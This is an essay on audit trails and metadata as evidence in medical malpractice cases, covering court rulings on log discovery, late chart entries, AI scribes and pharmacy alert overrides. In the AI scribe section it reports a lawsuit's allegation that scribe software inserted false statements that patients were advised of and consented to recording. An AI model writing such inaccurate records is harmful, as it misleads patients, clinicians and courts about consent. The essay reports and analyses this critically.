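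The patient's expert concluded that someone had deliberately manipulated the files. The law firm's explanation was more mundane. A paralegal had no program that could open one of the files, so she converted all three to PDF, and the firm said that any missing time stamps were missing when the files arrived. That could account for the unreadable pages. It doesn't obviously account for another discrepancy the expert reported, which was that a log of the whole chart listed 153 updates over sixteen days in June 2023 while a log of the individual notes listed none. (The two logs may simply record different kinds of event. Chung testified that she had corrected only typos and dates.)

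In February 2026 Kelley ordered Chung's side to forward the original files and separately subpoenaed CureMD for fuller reports. Kelley had no jurisdiction over CureMD on the motions before the court, so could not make the company let the expert inspect its systems. Peck had to pay the company's costs. CureMD's log is independent of Chung, but that independence is worth little if the log reaches the patient damaged, through Chung's lawyers. An organisation that uses an AI agent hosted by another company could be in much the same position as Chung, depending on who owns the log under its contract.

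### Cost, privacy and looking at the live system

The New Jersey case, *Lasiw*, contains the fullest argument about burden. Richard Lasiw died soon after leaving Hackensack University Medical Center, and his widow, Michele, wanted an expert to inspect his record on the hospital's own system. The hospital objected that the software was proprietary, that upgrades had changed how it displayed records, that the pandemic had stretched its staff, and that other patients' data might be exposed. It also cited the risk of ransomware and said that if a court allowed the inspection, Michele's lawyers should carry at least $5 million in insurance against cyberattacks and other crimes.

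The expert's proposal was modest. A hospital employee would log in and control the mouse while she watched, for a few hours, with no storage devices. Messano called this "eminently reasonable". Under New Jersey's rules, the party holding the metadata has to prove that producing it would be an undue burden. The hospital wanted Lasiw's lawyers to list the entries for which they needed metadata, but they had no way of knowing which entries had any. (Some states start from the opposite presumption. In Illinois, as Messano notes, the party asking for metadata has to justify an exception.)

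The hospital's point about volume was stronger than its point about ransomware. An access log for one patient is fairly easy to produce, but a full history of the edits to every note is harder. The metadata for one of Richard Lasiw's notes took up five pages, and his lawyers spoke of 10,000 entries. If that note was typical, a complete printout would run to 50,000 pages. Inspecting the record on a screen avoids most of that work, because the expert can choose what to copy.

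The appeal court did set limits, which Marshall Dennehey's *A Hospital's Metadata Is Subject to Inspection in New Jersey Medical Malpractice* (2023) summarizes. The inspection could last no more than four hours, nobody could record it, and lawyers for both sides could attend. The court also refused most of a request for nearly a year of audit trail after the discharge, since the chart contained only one entry from that period. This part of the request looked the most speculative, and it covered far more time than the 17 days Vargas had asked for.

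Six years earlier, in *Borum v. Smith* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky had allowed a similar inspection. Nichole Borum, who was 23, killed herself three weeks after a doctor doubled her antidepressant dose, gave her a six-month supply and scheduled the next visit for a year later. Her estate wanted the complete audit trail and to view her record in the system. The defendants argued that access would breach their software licence from Epic and violate copyright law, a computer hacking statute and HIPAA. The court rejected all four arguments. It reasoned that a private contract can't block court-ordered discovery, that access under a court order is authorized, and that HIPAA's rules allow for such orders.

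The law firm Bricker Graydon asks in *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* why anyone would need an inspection after receiving the full log. One reason is that a log entry may name a screen without showing what was on it. An inspection can help show what the user saw, although upgrades may have changed the screen since the entry was made.

The court also refused the estate's requests that the doctor use the system during her deposition and that the defendants create a fictitious "test patient" so the estate's lawyers could try out the software. The court reasoned that discovery is for learning facts that already exist, and that a test patient would create new ones. A hospital could raise the same objection if a patient's lawyer asked it to rerun an AI agent on an old case to see what the agent would do.

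Hospitals also try to withhold particular log entries. In *Hall v. Flannery*, a federal case in Illinois, a child had died after brain surgery and the parent had received two charts that appeared to differ, according to *Is Metadata Privileged?* in Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS. The hospital was willing to produce most of the log, but not the entries showing what its peer review committee and risk managers had looked at afterwards. Peer review is a hospital's internal examination of its doctors' work, and state laws keep the discussions confidential so that reviewers will be candid.

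Wilkerson (2015), in *Hall v. Flannery*, ordered the hospital to produce the whole log. The log showed who had viewed which part of the chart and when, but not what the reviewers had said. It was not lawyers' work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, because the software had generated it automatically. Wilkerson treated the log as part of the medical record, which is the opposite of Ottenwess's view. In the same order, Wilkerson refused to let the parent add a computer forensics expert or a claim of fraud over the record, because it was too late in the case for either. The ruling came on May 1, 2015, and the trial was due to start on June 15, so the parent would have the log only a few weeks before trial and no forensics expert to explain it to the jury.

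### When the log really is gone

According to the law firm Skadden (2018), until 2015 the federal rules largely protected an organisation that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of its computers. The current Rule 37(e) replaced that protection with its tests of reasonable steps and intent. The rule covers only data that can't be replaced, so it provides no penalty when an employee deliberately deletes a log but a copy turns up in a backup, although a judge might punish the attempt under the court's general powers. New York courts use their own rules, but under the federal rule, the signs in the *Harms* depositions that the trails had survived would have supported an order to produce them and weakened any claim for their loss.

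Intent is hard to prove, as *Fahrenbruch v. Gesquiere* shows. Larry Fahrenbruch's heart stopped during spinal surgery in Colorado in 2017, and he suffered permanent brain damage. The anesthesia monitor had recorded his vital signs automatically, and staff could have printed the data or copied it to a USB drive. After the ambulance left, they cleaned the room, which routinely includes putting the anesthesia monitors in standby mode. When the anesthesiologist went back for the data 20 or 30 minutes after the ambulance's departure, the monitor was off and the data was lost. Nobody knows who turned it off. The only surviving record of the vital signs was the anesthesiologist's handwritten notes, which described them as normal throughout. One of Fahrenbruch's experts called the written figures "not medically possible".

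In a June 2021 order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado denied Fahrenbruch's motion for spoliation sanctions but refused to dismiss the claim against the surgery centre. It held that Fahrenbruch could rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that allows an inference of negligence from the kind of event that rarely happens without it. The case could continue without the log, but the patient had to build it on medical experts and inference, with no machine record to compare with the handwritten one.

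Courts may also require some evidence of what the missing record contained. In *Hamre v. Mizra*, a malpractice case in New York's federal court that predates the current rule, the defendants had failed to keep a chart of the patient's temperature over several days. The magistrate judge found no bad faith and refused sanctions, including an adverse inference. *Without Some Evidence That Missing Documents Would Have Been Favorable to Case* (2005), a summary of the case, attributes the refusal to a lack of evidence that the chart would have helped the plaintiff. Patients face a similar problem under *Punter*, but it is worse here because nobody can ever look at the missing chart to see who was right.

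Losing records can hurt the defence as well. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, warns that lost evidence can prevent a doctor from defending good care. The log may be a doctor's best proof that they opened a test result in time.

Hospitals often set their own policy on how long to keep a log, because the Security Rule's provision on audit controls sets no period. Another provision, 45 CFR 164.316, requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether that covers raw access logs. Even six years can be too short. A log from May 2012 would have been six years old in May 2018, ten months before the appeal court ordered Wyckoff Heights to produce Vargas's. By then the hospital had long had a duty to preserve his log because of the lawsuit. Before a patient sues, a hospital may have no such duty, so it helps if lawyers write early to ask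 it to keep the audit trail for specific dates. They should also write to any outside company that holds the log, although a company that isn't a party to the lawsuit may have no duty to comply until it receives a subpoena.

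## Notes entered late and notes written by software

Lawyers who get a log often use it to work out when a note was written. With a paper chart, they might have hired a handwriting expert to compare inks and pen strokes. Corboy & Demetrio (2014), a law firm that represents injured patients, told other lawyers that audit trails had made such experts unnecessary for dating an "exculpatory note". An electronic chart can store several timestamps for one entry, and they may be hours apart.

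| Time | What it marks | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When the care happened | Often the clinician, who types a time or accepts a default |
| Creation | When someone began the entry | The computer's clock |
| Last edit | When someone last changed the text | The computer's clock |
| Signature | When someone adopted the entry as final | The computer's clock |

Suppose a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure at 3:15 a.m., types it in at 6:40 and signs the entry at 7:05. The printed chart may show only 3:15, as if the nurse had typed the reading at the bedside. The delay may be justified. A nurse dealing with a haemorrhage should leave the typing until later, and the software has to accept earlier times so that staff can record such care accurately. But a late entry relies on memory or a scrap of paper, and its writer may already know how the patient fared, which can influence even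 an honest account.

Some systems also record where someone made an entry, according to *EHRs Can Work Against You in Court* (2018), an article for clinicians. It warns that locked notes can cause confusion too. Many systems lock a note once someone signs it, so later additions have to be entered separately, and a reader may not notice which parts were added later.

### A nurse's entries at fifteen-minute intervals

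In July 2008 a woman expecting twins went to Virginia Hospital Center in Arlington at midnight to have labour induced. The obstetrician went to sleep in the doctors' lounge, leaving a nurse and a doctor in training to call him if needed. Overnight, the fetal monitor showed worrying signs in one twin, Keren Kipoliongo. At about 8:15 a.m. the obstetrician decided on a Caesarean section. He operated after 9 a.m. and found that Keren had died. Her sister survived. This account comes from the Patrick Malone firm, which represented the family, so it gives only one side.

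The nurse's observations carried very regular times, such as 15, 30 and 45 minutes past the hour. The computerized record showed that she had entered most of them hours later, and a whole series after her shift had ended. When the family's lawyers asked her about the regular times, she said that she made rounds every 15 minutes. The lawyers then asked for the records of the other patients she had been monitoring, and a judge ordered the hospital to produce them with the names blacked out. They showed that she had recorded observations of a second patient at exactly the same times, which the firm concluded would have required her to be in two places at once.

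That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A nurse who walked from one room to the next and recorded each check to the nearest quarter hour would leave the same pattern, and so would a charting form with one column for every 15 minutes. The matching times do mean that nobody should read "3:15" as the exact minute of an observation. The delay is more damaging, because rounds every 15 minutes from midnight to 7 a.m. come to 28 for each patient, and it is hard to believe that anyone could accurately recall two such sets hours later without written notes.

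The fetal monitor offered a better check because it did not depend on the nurse's memory. Its alarm sounded 12 times that night, and by the firm's account the nurse answered it once. Most of the time, someone at the nurses' station pressed a reset button, which silenced the alarm but did not recover a baby's lost signal. Hours went by with no tracing of Keren's heartbeat. If the nurse had charted a heart rate for Keren during one of those gaps, the monitor's record would have contradicted the entry. The monitor's data was still not independent of the hospital, which owned the equipment.

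The firm mentions no verdict or settlement, and the only ruling it describes is the order to produce the other patients' records. That order mattered because the pattern was visible only when two charts were compared. If the judge had limited discovery to the mother's chart, the nurse's explanation would have gone unchallenged.

### A note signed the next evening

Marat Zhvanetskiy was 87 when he went to Dr. Yevgeniy Sorokin, a pain specialist in Brooklyn, about his back. At his second visit, on June 17, 2019, the pain was worse, his legs were weak and he had trouble walking. Sorokin injected a steroid into his lower spine. Afterwards Zhvanetskiy could not walk, and Sorokin gave him a wheelchair to get home. Sorokin phoned the next day and told him to go to an emergency room. Zhvanetskiy arrived at 1:51 p.m., and the hospital eventually diagnosed abnormal blood vessels in his spine, which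 had bled.

*Zhvanetskiy v Sorokin* (2025), from the Supreme Court, Kings County, depended partly on whether Sorokin had advised his patient, Zhvanetskiy, to go to the hospital on June 17. Sorokin wrote in the chart that he had stressed the need for a new MRI scan, but that the patient was "apprehensive about proceeding to the hospital immediately". Zhvanetskiy testified that Sorokin never advised him to go. Sorokin signed the note on the evening of June 18, after the hospital had admitted Zhvanetskiy, and nobody knew when he had created it.

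Sorokin asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a court grants only if no important fact is in dispute. His expert argued that a doctor cannot call an ambulance for a patient who refuses to go. Judge Consuelo Mallafre Melendez pointed out that the refusal was in dispute and left the question to a jury. The conflict between the two men's accounts alone would probably have been enough to send it to a jury, because judges don't decide at this stage which witness to believe.

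The late signature matters more to how jurors should weigh the note. A note written during a visit, before anyone knows the outcome, is usually better evidence of a conversation than either person's memory years later. If Sorokin wrote his the following evening, it is closer to an early version of his testimony. If he wrote it on June 17 and only signed it late, it deserves more trust, but not complete trust, because he already had reason to worry about a patient who couldn't walk after an injection. A creation time would not settle this either, because doctors often start a note during a visit and finish it later. The lawyers would need the edit history to find out when the sentence about the hospital was added.

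Even an authentic note might not clear Sorokin. Zhvanetskiy's expert argued that a doctor should not have given the injection to a patient with new, unexplained symptoms, however reluctant he was to go to hospital.

Zhvanetskiy also asked the court to penalize Sorokin and the medical office for failing to keep and hand over the metadata and audit trail. Melendez denied the request but allowed him to make it again at trial. She reasoned that the penalty for spoliation might include an adverse inference, and that such relief is "best determined at trial". Waiting makes practical sense because by then the judge will know how much depends on the note and why the data is missing. But it puts the patient at a disadvantage in settlement talks. Melendez ordered the parties to a settlement conference 12 days later, where Zhvanetskiy's lawyers would have to bargain without knowing what she would tell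 the jury about the gap. She also dismissed the medical office from the case because Sorokin was an independent contractor there. An adverse inference would now hurt only Sorokin, even if the office had been responsible for the data.

### Suspicious entries with technical causes

Some entries that look like tampering are products of the software. In *Health Record Audit Trails*, Rush retells a dispute involving NorthShore University HealthSystem from a 2010 article in the *Journal of AHIMA*, a magazine for medical records professionals. The plaintiff already distrusted the chart. The audit trail then listed a doctor's order as "accepted", but the order wasn't in the chart, as if the hospital had erased or withheld it. In that system, "accept" could mean that someone had accepted, pended, filed or shared an item. Here, someone had pended the order, or set it aside unfinished. Nobody ever carried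 it out, so it never reached the chart.

Rush describes another hospital's log in which one user appeared to open dozens of documents in the same second. The hospital's IT department showed that this was physically impossible. Its best explanation was that opening one document made the system list the whole batch as opened. The log therefore could not be used to tell which document the user had viewed.

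In both disputes, the party under suspicion was also the party best placed to explain the log. A plaintiff might reasonably want to check the explanation by entering an order for a fictitious patient, setting it aside and seeing what the log records, but the Kentucky court refused to order that kind of experiment in *Borum*.

One lawsuit shows what can happen when nobody can check a record. *Discovery Beyond Documents*, by the computer expert Curtin (2009), describes a woman in her thirties who died in August 2002, a week after a dialysis session at a clinic. Her family sued. More than six years into the lawsuit, the clinic produced her records again, with a letter saying that new printing software had changed the format. The new copy contained a note that someone had called a doctor for orders at a critical moment, along with a signature missing from the earlier copy. The lawyers couldn't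 question the person named there, who had since died.

Curtin explains how such a change could be innocent. The program assembles each page of an electronic chart from separate database tables whenever someone asks for it. In Curtin's simplified example, a signature is a number in one column of the table of bedside notes. A new version of the program might display a signature that the old version had left out, but the printed page would look the same if someone had added the number years after the patient died.

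To find out which had happened, Curtin wanted the underlying data and any logs of database activity. The clinic had replaced its servers and converted its database during the lawsuit, and its routine backups went back only about a month. The software vendor had refused to tell the clinic how it stored the data. Then a three-year-old backup tape turned up, but the clinic's lawyers would let Curtin see only a projection of the program's ordinary screens. The case settled shortly before a hearing on the dispute, and the date of the signature was still unknown.

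### Notes drafted from a recording

An AI scribe is software that records a visit and drafts a note from the recording. Usually, a phone or computer records the conversation, a vendor's system transcribes and summarizes it, and the clinician edits the draft and signs it into the chart. With some early products, people at an outside company reviewed the draft first. Newer ones skip that step, so the clinician may be the only person who reads the note before it becomes part of the record.

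Scribes could settle some disputes about timing, because they produce a draft soon after the visit and the recording preserves what people said. If Sorokin had used a scribe and someone had kept the audio, a jury could hear whether he recommended the hospital. But scribes also create a new problem of authorship, because a doctor who would otherwise have composed the note may sign a draft without reading all of it.

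*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, began using a software scribe called Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo, who is suing Sharp, learned from his notes that one of its clinics had recorded his appointment that July. His complaint alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

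According to the complaint, the clinic apologized when Saucedo contacted it, acknowledged the recording and said the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. He filed the proposed class action on November 26, 2025. He wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. He estimates that the clinics may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp told de Marco it could not comment on pending litigation. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling or settlement by early December 2026, so these remain allegations.

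If the allegation about the inserted text is true, it weakens the case for treating signatures as proof of review. Most errors in a draft take some thought to catch, but a clinician would know whether they had just asked a patient for permission to record. A clinician who signed a false sentence about that either had not read it or did not bother to correct it. The sentence would also be worthless as evidence of consent, even for patients who did agree, because it would appear in the chart either way.

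An edit history could show whether the software or the clinician wrote the sentence. The recording would be better evidence, unless the clinician had asked for consent before switching it on. But Saucedo sued about four months after his appointment, and his audio had probably been deleted by then unless someone had deliberately saved it.

Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends replacing automatic consent wording with manual confirmation that leaves an audit trail, and storing the record of consent separately from the note fields. This would be an improvement, although clinicians can tick a box as thoughtlessly as they sign a note. UC San Diego Health told reporters for a story on the news site ArcaMax that it requires written consent once a year, plus spoken consent at every visit from the patient and everyone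 else in the room. The written form is useful evidence because the patient signs it, while the evidence for spoken consent is either the recording or the clinician's word.

Patients have since brought similar suits elsewhere. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* covers a federal case filed in California in April 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers a Pittsburgh case that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital, which allegedly let Abridge take recordings away and use them to improve its products. These cases are mainly about privacy, but they could reveal facts that matter in malpractice suits, such as what the vendor keeps and for how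 long.

Clinicians may not know those facts. Several at Kaiser Permanente, another Abridge customer, said that nobody had told them how long the company kept recordings, where it stored them or who could access them, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A doctor who doesn't know that a recording lasts only a month is unlikely to ask anyone to save it after a visit that went badly.

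### Who can hear the recording

In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael saw her doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state by video. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes the visit as their last. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor withdrew from her care. Scribe software called DAX had recorded the conversation. Raphael asked for the audio, the clinic refused, and she sued in *Raphael v. Mantei*.

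Washington law entitles patients to copies of their recorded health information, except information that is compiled and used "solely" for purposes such as litigation, quality assurance or administration. On August 7, 2026, a trial judge ruled that helping a doctor prepare a written record is an administrative purpose, so the clinic did not have to hand over the ambient AI tool's audio recording. In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article for the American Medical Association (AMA), Henry calls the ruling a win for physicians and reports that it is believed to be among the first on the technology.

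The AMA and two Washington medical groups had filed a brief on the clinic's side. They compared the recording to dictation or a doctor's handwritten jottings, which have never been part of the official record. On their view, only the final note counts, because only it reflects the doctor's professional judgment. The comparison is reasonable for the recording's purpose, but the two are very different as evidence. Dictation is the doctor's own account, given after the visit. A recording also contains the patient's words, and it can show whether the doctor gave advice that the note omits or never gave advice that the note includes.

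The argument also depends heavily on the doctor's review. If the signed note deserves its status because a doctor applied judgment to the draft, a patient who doubts the doctor did so has a fair reason to compare the note with the draft and the recording. The ruling makes that comparison harder for patients who have not sued. It concerns a patient's right to copies and does not decide what a court can order in discovery, where the audio of a disputed conversation would usually be relevant. The AMA and its allies want protection in discovery too.

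Privacy, like the clinics' own interest, favors deleting recordings. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to be able to delete them quickly on request, and many patients would want that for a conversation about their mental health. But a patient who asks for deletion may regret it if the note later turns out to be wrong.

### What a signature proves

A signature on a note makes the clinician legally responsible for the text and also has value as evidence. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that clinicians answer for mistakes in their notes even when software wrote them. As of September 2026, there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though one physician and lawyer Brady interviewed cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

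A signature proves that someone using the clinician's account completed the signing step at a certain time. When clinicians usually typed their own notes, it also suggested that the signer knew what the note said. That inference is weaker when a software scribe wrote the note. The same is true wherever people sign what software has prepared, including when insurers' doctors sign denials in batches.

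Edits are much better evidence that a doctor read a draft than signatures are. If the doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee" before signing, they must have read that sentence and compared it with what they knew, but they may not have read the rest.

A hospital that kept each draft could calculate how often its clinicians made changes, and how much they changed. Public figures on this are hard to find. A low rate of edits would also be ambiguous, like a long run of approvals, unless someone knew how many drafts contained errors. The hospital would learn more by taking a random sample of visits, comparing the recordings with the signed notes and counting the errors that remained. Suppose reviewers found mistakes in 20 of 100 drafts, and the doctors had corrected 18 of them before signing. That would be good evidence that the doctors generally review drafts, though it wouldn't prove that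 a doctor had read one particular note. If the doctors had corrected only two, the hospital would have trouble defending a claim that they check every draft. Thirty days is long enough for a hospital to run this check, even if it is too short for most lawsuits.

Counting edits would also give clinicians a reason to make pointless ones. A doctor could add a comma to every draft and never appear to sign one unchanged, so anyone relying on the edit history needs to see which words changed. A closing line such as "I have reviewed this note and confirm that it is accurate" would be even easier to produce. If the software added that line to every draft, it would have the same defect as the consent sentence in the Sharp complaint.

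## Baker v. Arbor Drugs: a warning the pharmacist never saw

The person responsible for a decision may not read a warning from software, just as they may not read a drafted note. The Michigan Court of Appeals dealt with an unread warning in *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (Jansen, 1996).

Robert Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that can cause severe complications when combined with certain foods or medicines. He knew this and was careful. On February 26, 1992, he saw a doctor about a cold. He later told his wife, Robin, that he had mentioned the Parnate twice, and the doctor's notes listed it. The doctor still prescribed an antibiotic and Tavist-D, a decongestant that people on Parnate should not take. Baker went to the Arbor Drugs store in Wyandotte, which had filled his Parnate prescription 11 days earlier. He took the new medicines at home and had a stroke that evening.

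Arbor's computer system, Arbortech Plus, had detected the interaction. Penelope Serafim, the pharmacist who filled the prescriptions, testified that she never saw a warning, probably because a technician had overridden it. The letter "I" next to the price on the label made her sure the computer had detected the interaction. She also testified that she knew the two drugs were dangerous together and would not have filled the prescription if she had known Baker was on Parnate.

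The Bakers sued the doctor, the doctor's medical centre and Arbor. Robert Baker killed himself that July. He wrote in a note, among other things, that the stroke was too much for him. Robin Baker continued the lawsuit, and the doctor and the medical centre settled. In 1993 the trial judge ruled that the pharmacy owed Robert Baker no duty and dismissed the claims against Arbor. Robin Baker appealed.

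### What the letter "I" proved

The letter on the label is good evidence that the computer detected the interaction, but it doesn't show whom the system warned, who dismissed the warning, or whether the responsible person knew about it.

The opinion names no technician and mentions no record of an override, so Serafim's explanation seems to have been an inference. She might instead have cleared the warning herself and forgotten it. Or the computer might have printed the letter without showing anybody a warning, since her supervisor testified that the system was very new, unfinished and still in testing. A log of the override, with a time and a user account, would have helped distinguish between these explanations, unless the staff shared passwords.

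Technicians usually lack a pharmacist's training to judge drug interactions. If a technician cleared the warning, an entry reading "interaction overridden" would have been accurate, but a reader might have assumed that someone qualified had considered the risk.

Serafim had another chance to notice the problem when she filled the prescription, because the label had an "I" beside the price. Arbor's lawyers could have argued that she should have seen it, but a single letter is easy to miss, and she could not have learned from it which drugs were involved.

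### Three claims sent back for trial

Michigan courts had generally held that a pharmacist who correctly fills a valid prescription is not liable for harm the drug causes. An earlier case had left open whether a pharmacist is liable for filling two incompatible prescriptions. The appeal court also left that question open and relied on an older principle that someone who volunteers for a task must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no obligation to take it on.

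The court held that Arbor had voluntarily assumed a duty to use the system with due care by putting it into use and advertising it. In one commercial, Arbor described two drugs that were dangerous together and told viewers that Arbortech Plus "provides your Arbor pharmacist with your complete medication history". Arbor said this made its staff "aware of any possible medication interactions".

The court also revived a claim under Michigan's consumer protection law. A jury could find that Arbor had advertised the system as preventing this kind of interaction, and that Baker had relied on a false claim. Arbor argued that the law did not apply because the state pharmacy board regulated the company, but the court rejected this because the board had no power over advertising.

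The fraud claim required more, because Robin Baker would have to show that Arbor made a false statement, knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was true, and that her husband relied on it. The court found enough evidence of recklessness in the supervisor's testimony about the unfinished system. The evidence of reliance was weaker. The couple used only that store for prescriptions, and Robin Baker said she liked having their records on a computer. But her husband had filled his prescriptions there for over a year and the system was new, so the advertising may have had little effect on his choice of pharmacy.

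Jansen wrote that Arbor's claim that the system would detect the interaction was "false in this case", which is hard to reconcile with the letter on the label. The opinion's point that the system failed to inform the pharmacist is more convincing. Arbor had advertised an informed pharmacist as well as a computer, and by Serafim's account the pharmacist never saw the computer's warning.

The court sent all three claims back to the trial court because a jury could reasonably decide them either way. It did not find Arbor liable on any of them. On the negligence claim, Robin Baker would still have had to prove that Arbor used the system carelessly and that this caused the stroke.

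Other courts have accepted a volunteered duty but limited it. Powell (2001), in *Sanderson v. Eckerd Corp*, saw no reason why it could not apply to a Florida pharmacist "in a proper case", but noted that it covers only what the volunteer undertook. Alyce Sanderson, who was suing over the death of Samuel Sanderson, relied on Eckerd's alleged promise in its advertising that its computer would detect drug interactions and warn customers. Her complaint was defective because she didn't allege that he had taken the drugs. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2001) added that she also hadn't alleged that the pharmacist had begun to carry out the advertised promise, and the advertisement alone was not enough.

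A pharmacy can also assume a duty through the information it gives customers. ElderLawAnswers' *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* summarizes a Massachusetts case in which CVS gave a man a list of his medicine's side effects. The list omitted the one that left him permanently impotent. The state's highest court upheld a $357,000 award because he could reasonably have taken the list as complete.

### Overrides at three other pharmacies

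In 1993 a Wal-Mart pharmacy in McHenry, Illinois, supplied Heidi Happel with Toradol, a painkiller unsafe for people with her aspirin allergy, and she went into anaphylactic shock. The Illinois Supreme Court decided her case, *Happel v. Wal-Mart*, in 2002. *Klasch v. Walgreen Co* (Parraguirre, 2011) dealt with the death of Helen Klasch, a Nevada woman with a possible sulfa allergy who took Bactrim, a sulfa antibiotic, in 2006. *Carrozza v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc* (Saylor, 2019) dealt with a 2015 prescription for levofloxacin, a quinolone antibiotic. Kevin Carrozza developed a rash after taking it. CVS's computer had shown a "hard stop", its stronger type of warning.

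The evidence answers the four questions differently for each patient.

| Patient | Did the system warn? | Whom did it warn? | Who dismissed the warning? | Did the pharmacist know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | It detected the interaction | Unclear | Probably a technician | She testified that she did not |
| Happel | Probably | Presumably the pharmacist on duty | The pharmacist, according to her manager | She could not remember |
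| Klasch | Yes | Pharmacy staff, who told the patient | A pharmacist | Yes |
| Carrozza | Yes | The pharmacist | The pharmacist | Yes |

In *Happel*, the evidence that a warning had appeared was a description of how the software worked. The pharmacy's manager, Steven Odes, explained that an interaction warning would halt the process until the pharmacist entered a special code. He testified that the pharmacist, Florence Bowser, must have overridden the system because the prescription was filled. Bowser had "no memory of the entire incident", and she and Odes disagreed about whether he had been at work that day. His inference was reasonable, but it assumed that the computer held the right information about Toradol, that the warning worked and that nobody else used the code.

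Without a log, a lawyer may have to argue from what the software should have done. In *Kowalski v. Rose Drugs of Dardanelle, Inc.*, an Arkansas case, an expert testified that the prescriptions would have set off multiple interaction warnings on the store's software. A log could have shown whether the software gave those warnings.

Wal-Mart's procedure also required the pharmacist to call the doctor about such a warning. Bowser did not remember a call or any record of one. The doctor testified that he had not known that day that Toradol was unsafe for people with aspirin allergies, and would not have prescribed it if he had. His testimony makes it much more likely that nobody called. A missing record wouldn't prove much by itself, since people forget to write things down.

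Klasch's pharmacy did telephone her about the warning. An employee said that the computer had flagged the prescription because of her allergy. She reportedly replied that she had taken Bactrim before without trouble, and a pharmacist then overrode the flag. The parties disputed who had called. Klasch's caretaker, who was at the counter, was certain it was a man. Walgreens said it was the pharmacist, a woman, and she remembered making the call.

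An entry showing that the pharmacist overrode the flag would not establish who called Klasch, because the pharmacist could have overridden it after her own call or a colleague's. Who called could matter a lot, since any employee could tell Klasch that the computer had flagged an allergy, but a pharmacist would be better able to explain that a sulfa reaction is usually a minor rash but occasionally kills. Klasch's children argued that the warning she received was inadequate, and the court sent the case back because that question remained open.

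An override logged without its reasons can be misleading, as the hard stop in *Carrozza* shows. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Ignores "Hard Stop" in Computer* (2021) reports that the pharmacist, Richard Wokoske, did look into the warning, despite the headline. He found a 2009 note that Carrozza "states he has no quinolone allergy" and saw that CVS had filled three quinolone prescriptions for Carrozza between 2008 and 2010. Company policy left the decision to the pharmacist, and Wokoske dispensed the drug. A log of only the hard stop and the sale would not show whether he had investigated the warning or cleared it unread out of alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings when most are irrelevant. Overrides on hospital drug cabinets can be just as ambiguous.

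On appeal, Carrozza tried to dispute whether Wokoske had known about the earlier prescriptions. An audit trail showing that Wokoske's account opened the patient profile between the warning and the sale would have been good evidence that he knew about them. The courts did not need to decide the point because Carrozza had no qualified expert. His only expert, an allergist, admitted not knowing the standard of care for pharmacists. Saylor found no evidence that a hard stop forbade a sale, only testimony that it called for more research. *Carrozza v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc* (Katzmann, 2021) upheld the ruling for CVS and agreed that jurors could not judge the override without expert help.

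Jurors can be harsh when a case does reach them. In *Overriding a Computer Alert Leads to Liability*, Fink describes a pharmacist who received an alert about tramadol and methadone, two opioid painkillers, and did not discuss it with the patient, who died. The jury awarded the family $6 million and put 97% of the blame on the pharmacy chain, which was appealing when Fink wrote. But there was also evidence that the pharmacist had raised the methadone dose without asking the doctor, so it is hard to say how much the ignored alert contributed to the verdict.

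### A signature for advice

Pharmacies sometimes keep a record of the conversation that should follow a warning, and that record can also be weak evidence. Alice Nail, a Publix customer in Alabama, took a blood thinner in 1-milligram tablets, five times a day. In July 2006 her doctor's office changed the prescription to 5-milligram tablets but left the instructions as "use as directed". She kept taking five tablets a day and needed surgery for bleeding around her spinal cord.

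Publix produced a log that Nail had signed under a printed statement that it had offered her advice about the medicine. In *Nail v. Publix Super Markets, Inc*, Bolin (2011) says in the main text that she declined the advice by signing, but notes in a footnote that someone had ticked the box for "accepted" and added initials, and that no witness could say who had done either. Nail swore that nobody had offered her advice and that she thought she was signing only for the tablets. The pharmacist testified that she had advised Nail but could not remember what she had said.

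The court left the conflict for trial. The form was poor evidence of a conversation because one signature covered both receipt of the medicine and the statement about advice. Customers had to sign it to get the tablets, whether or not anyone had offered them advice. The automatic consent sentence in the Sharp complaint had much the same defect.

### Duties that do not depend on advertising

The Illinois and Nevada courts based the pharmacy's duty to warn on what it knew about the particular customer. In Illinois, a pharmacy that has a patient's allergies on file and knows that a drug is unsafe for that patient must warn the patient or the doctor. Nevada adopted a similar rule for any known risk specific to a customer. Neither duty depends on whether the pharmacy advertised, and the Illinois Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether Wal-Mart had voluntarily taken on a duty.

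Wal-Mart objected that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies if the answers could make them liable. The court replied that customers who answer such questions naturally expect the pharmacy to act on what they say. It also thought the burden was small, because a telephone call would be enough and Bowser already made one or two such calls a month. Wal-Mart's concern had some basis, since an organisation can avoid knowing something by not asking about it. But collecting the information would not have made customers any safer if Wal-Mart had no duty to use it.

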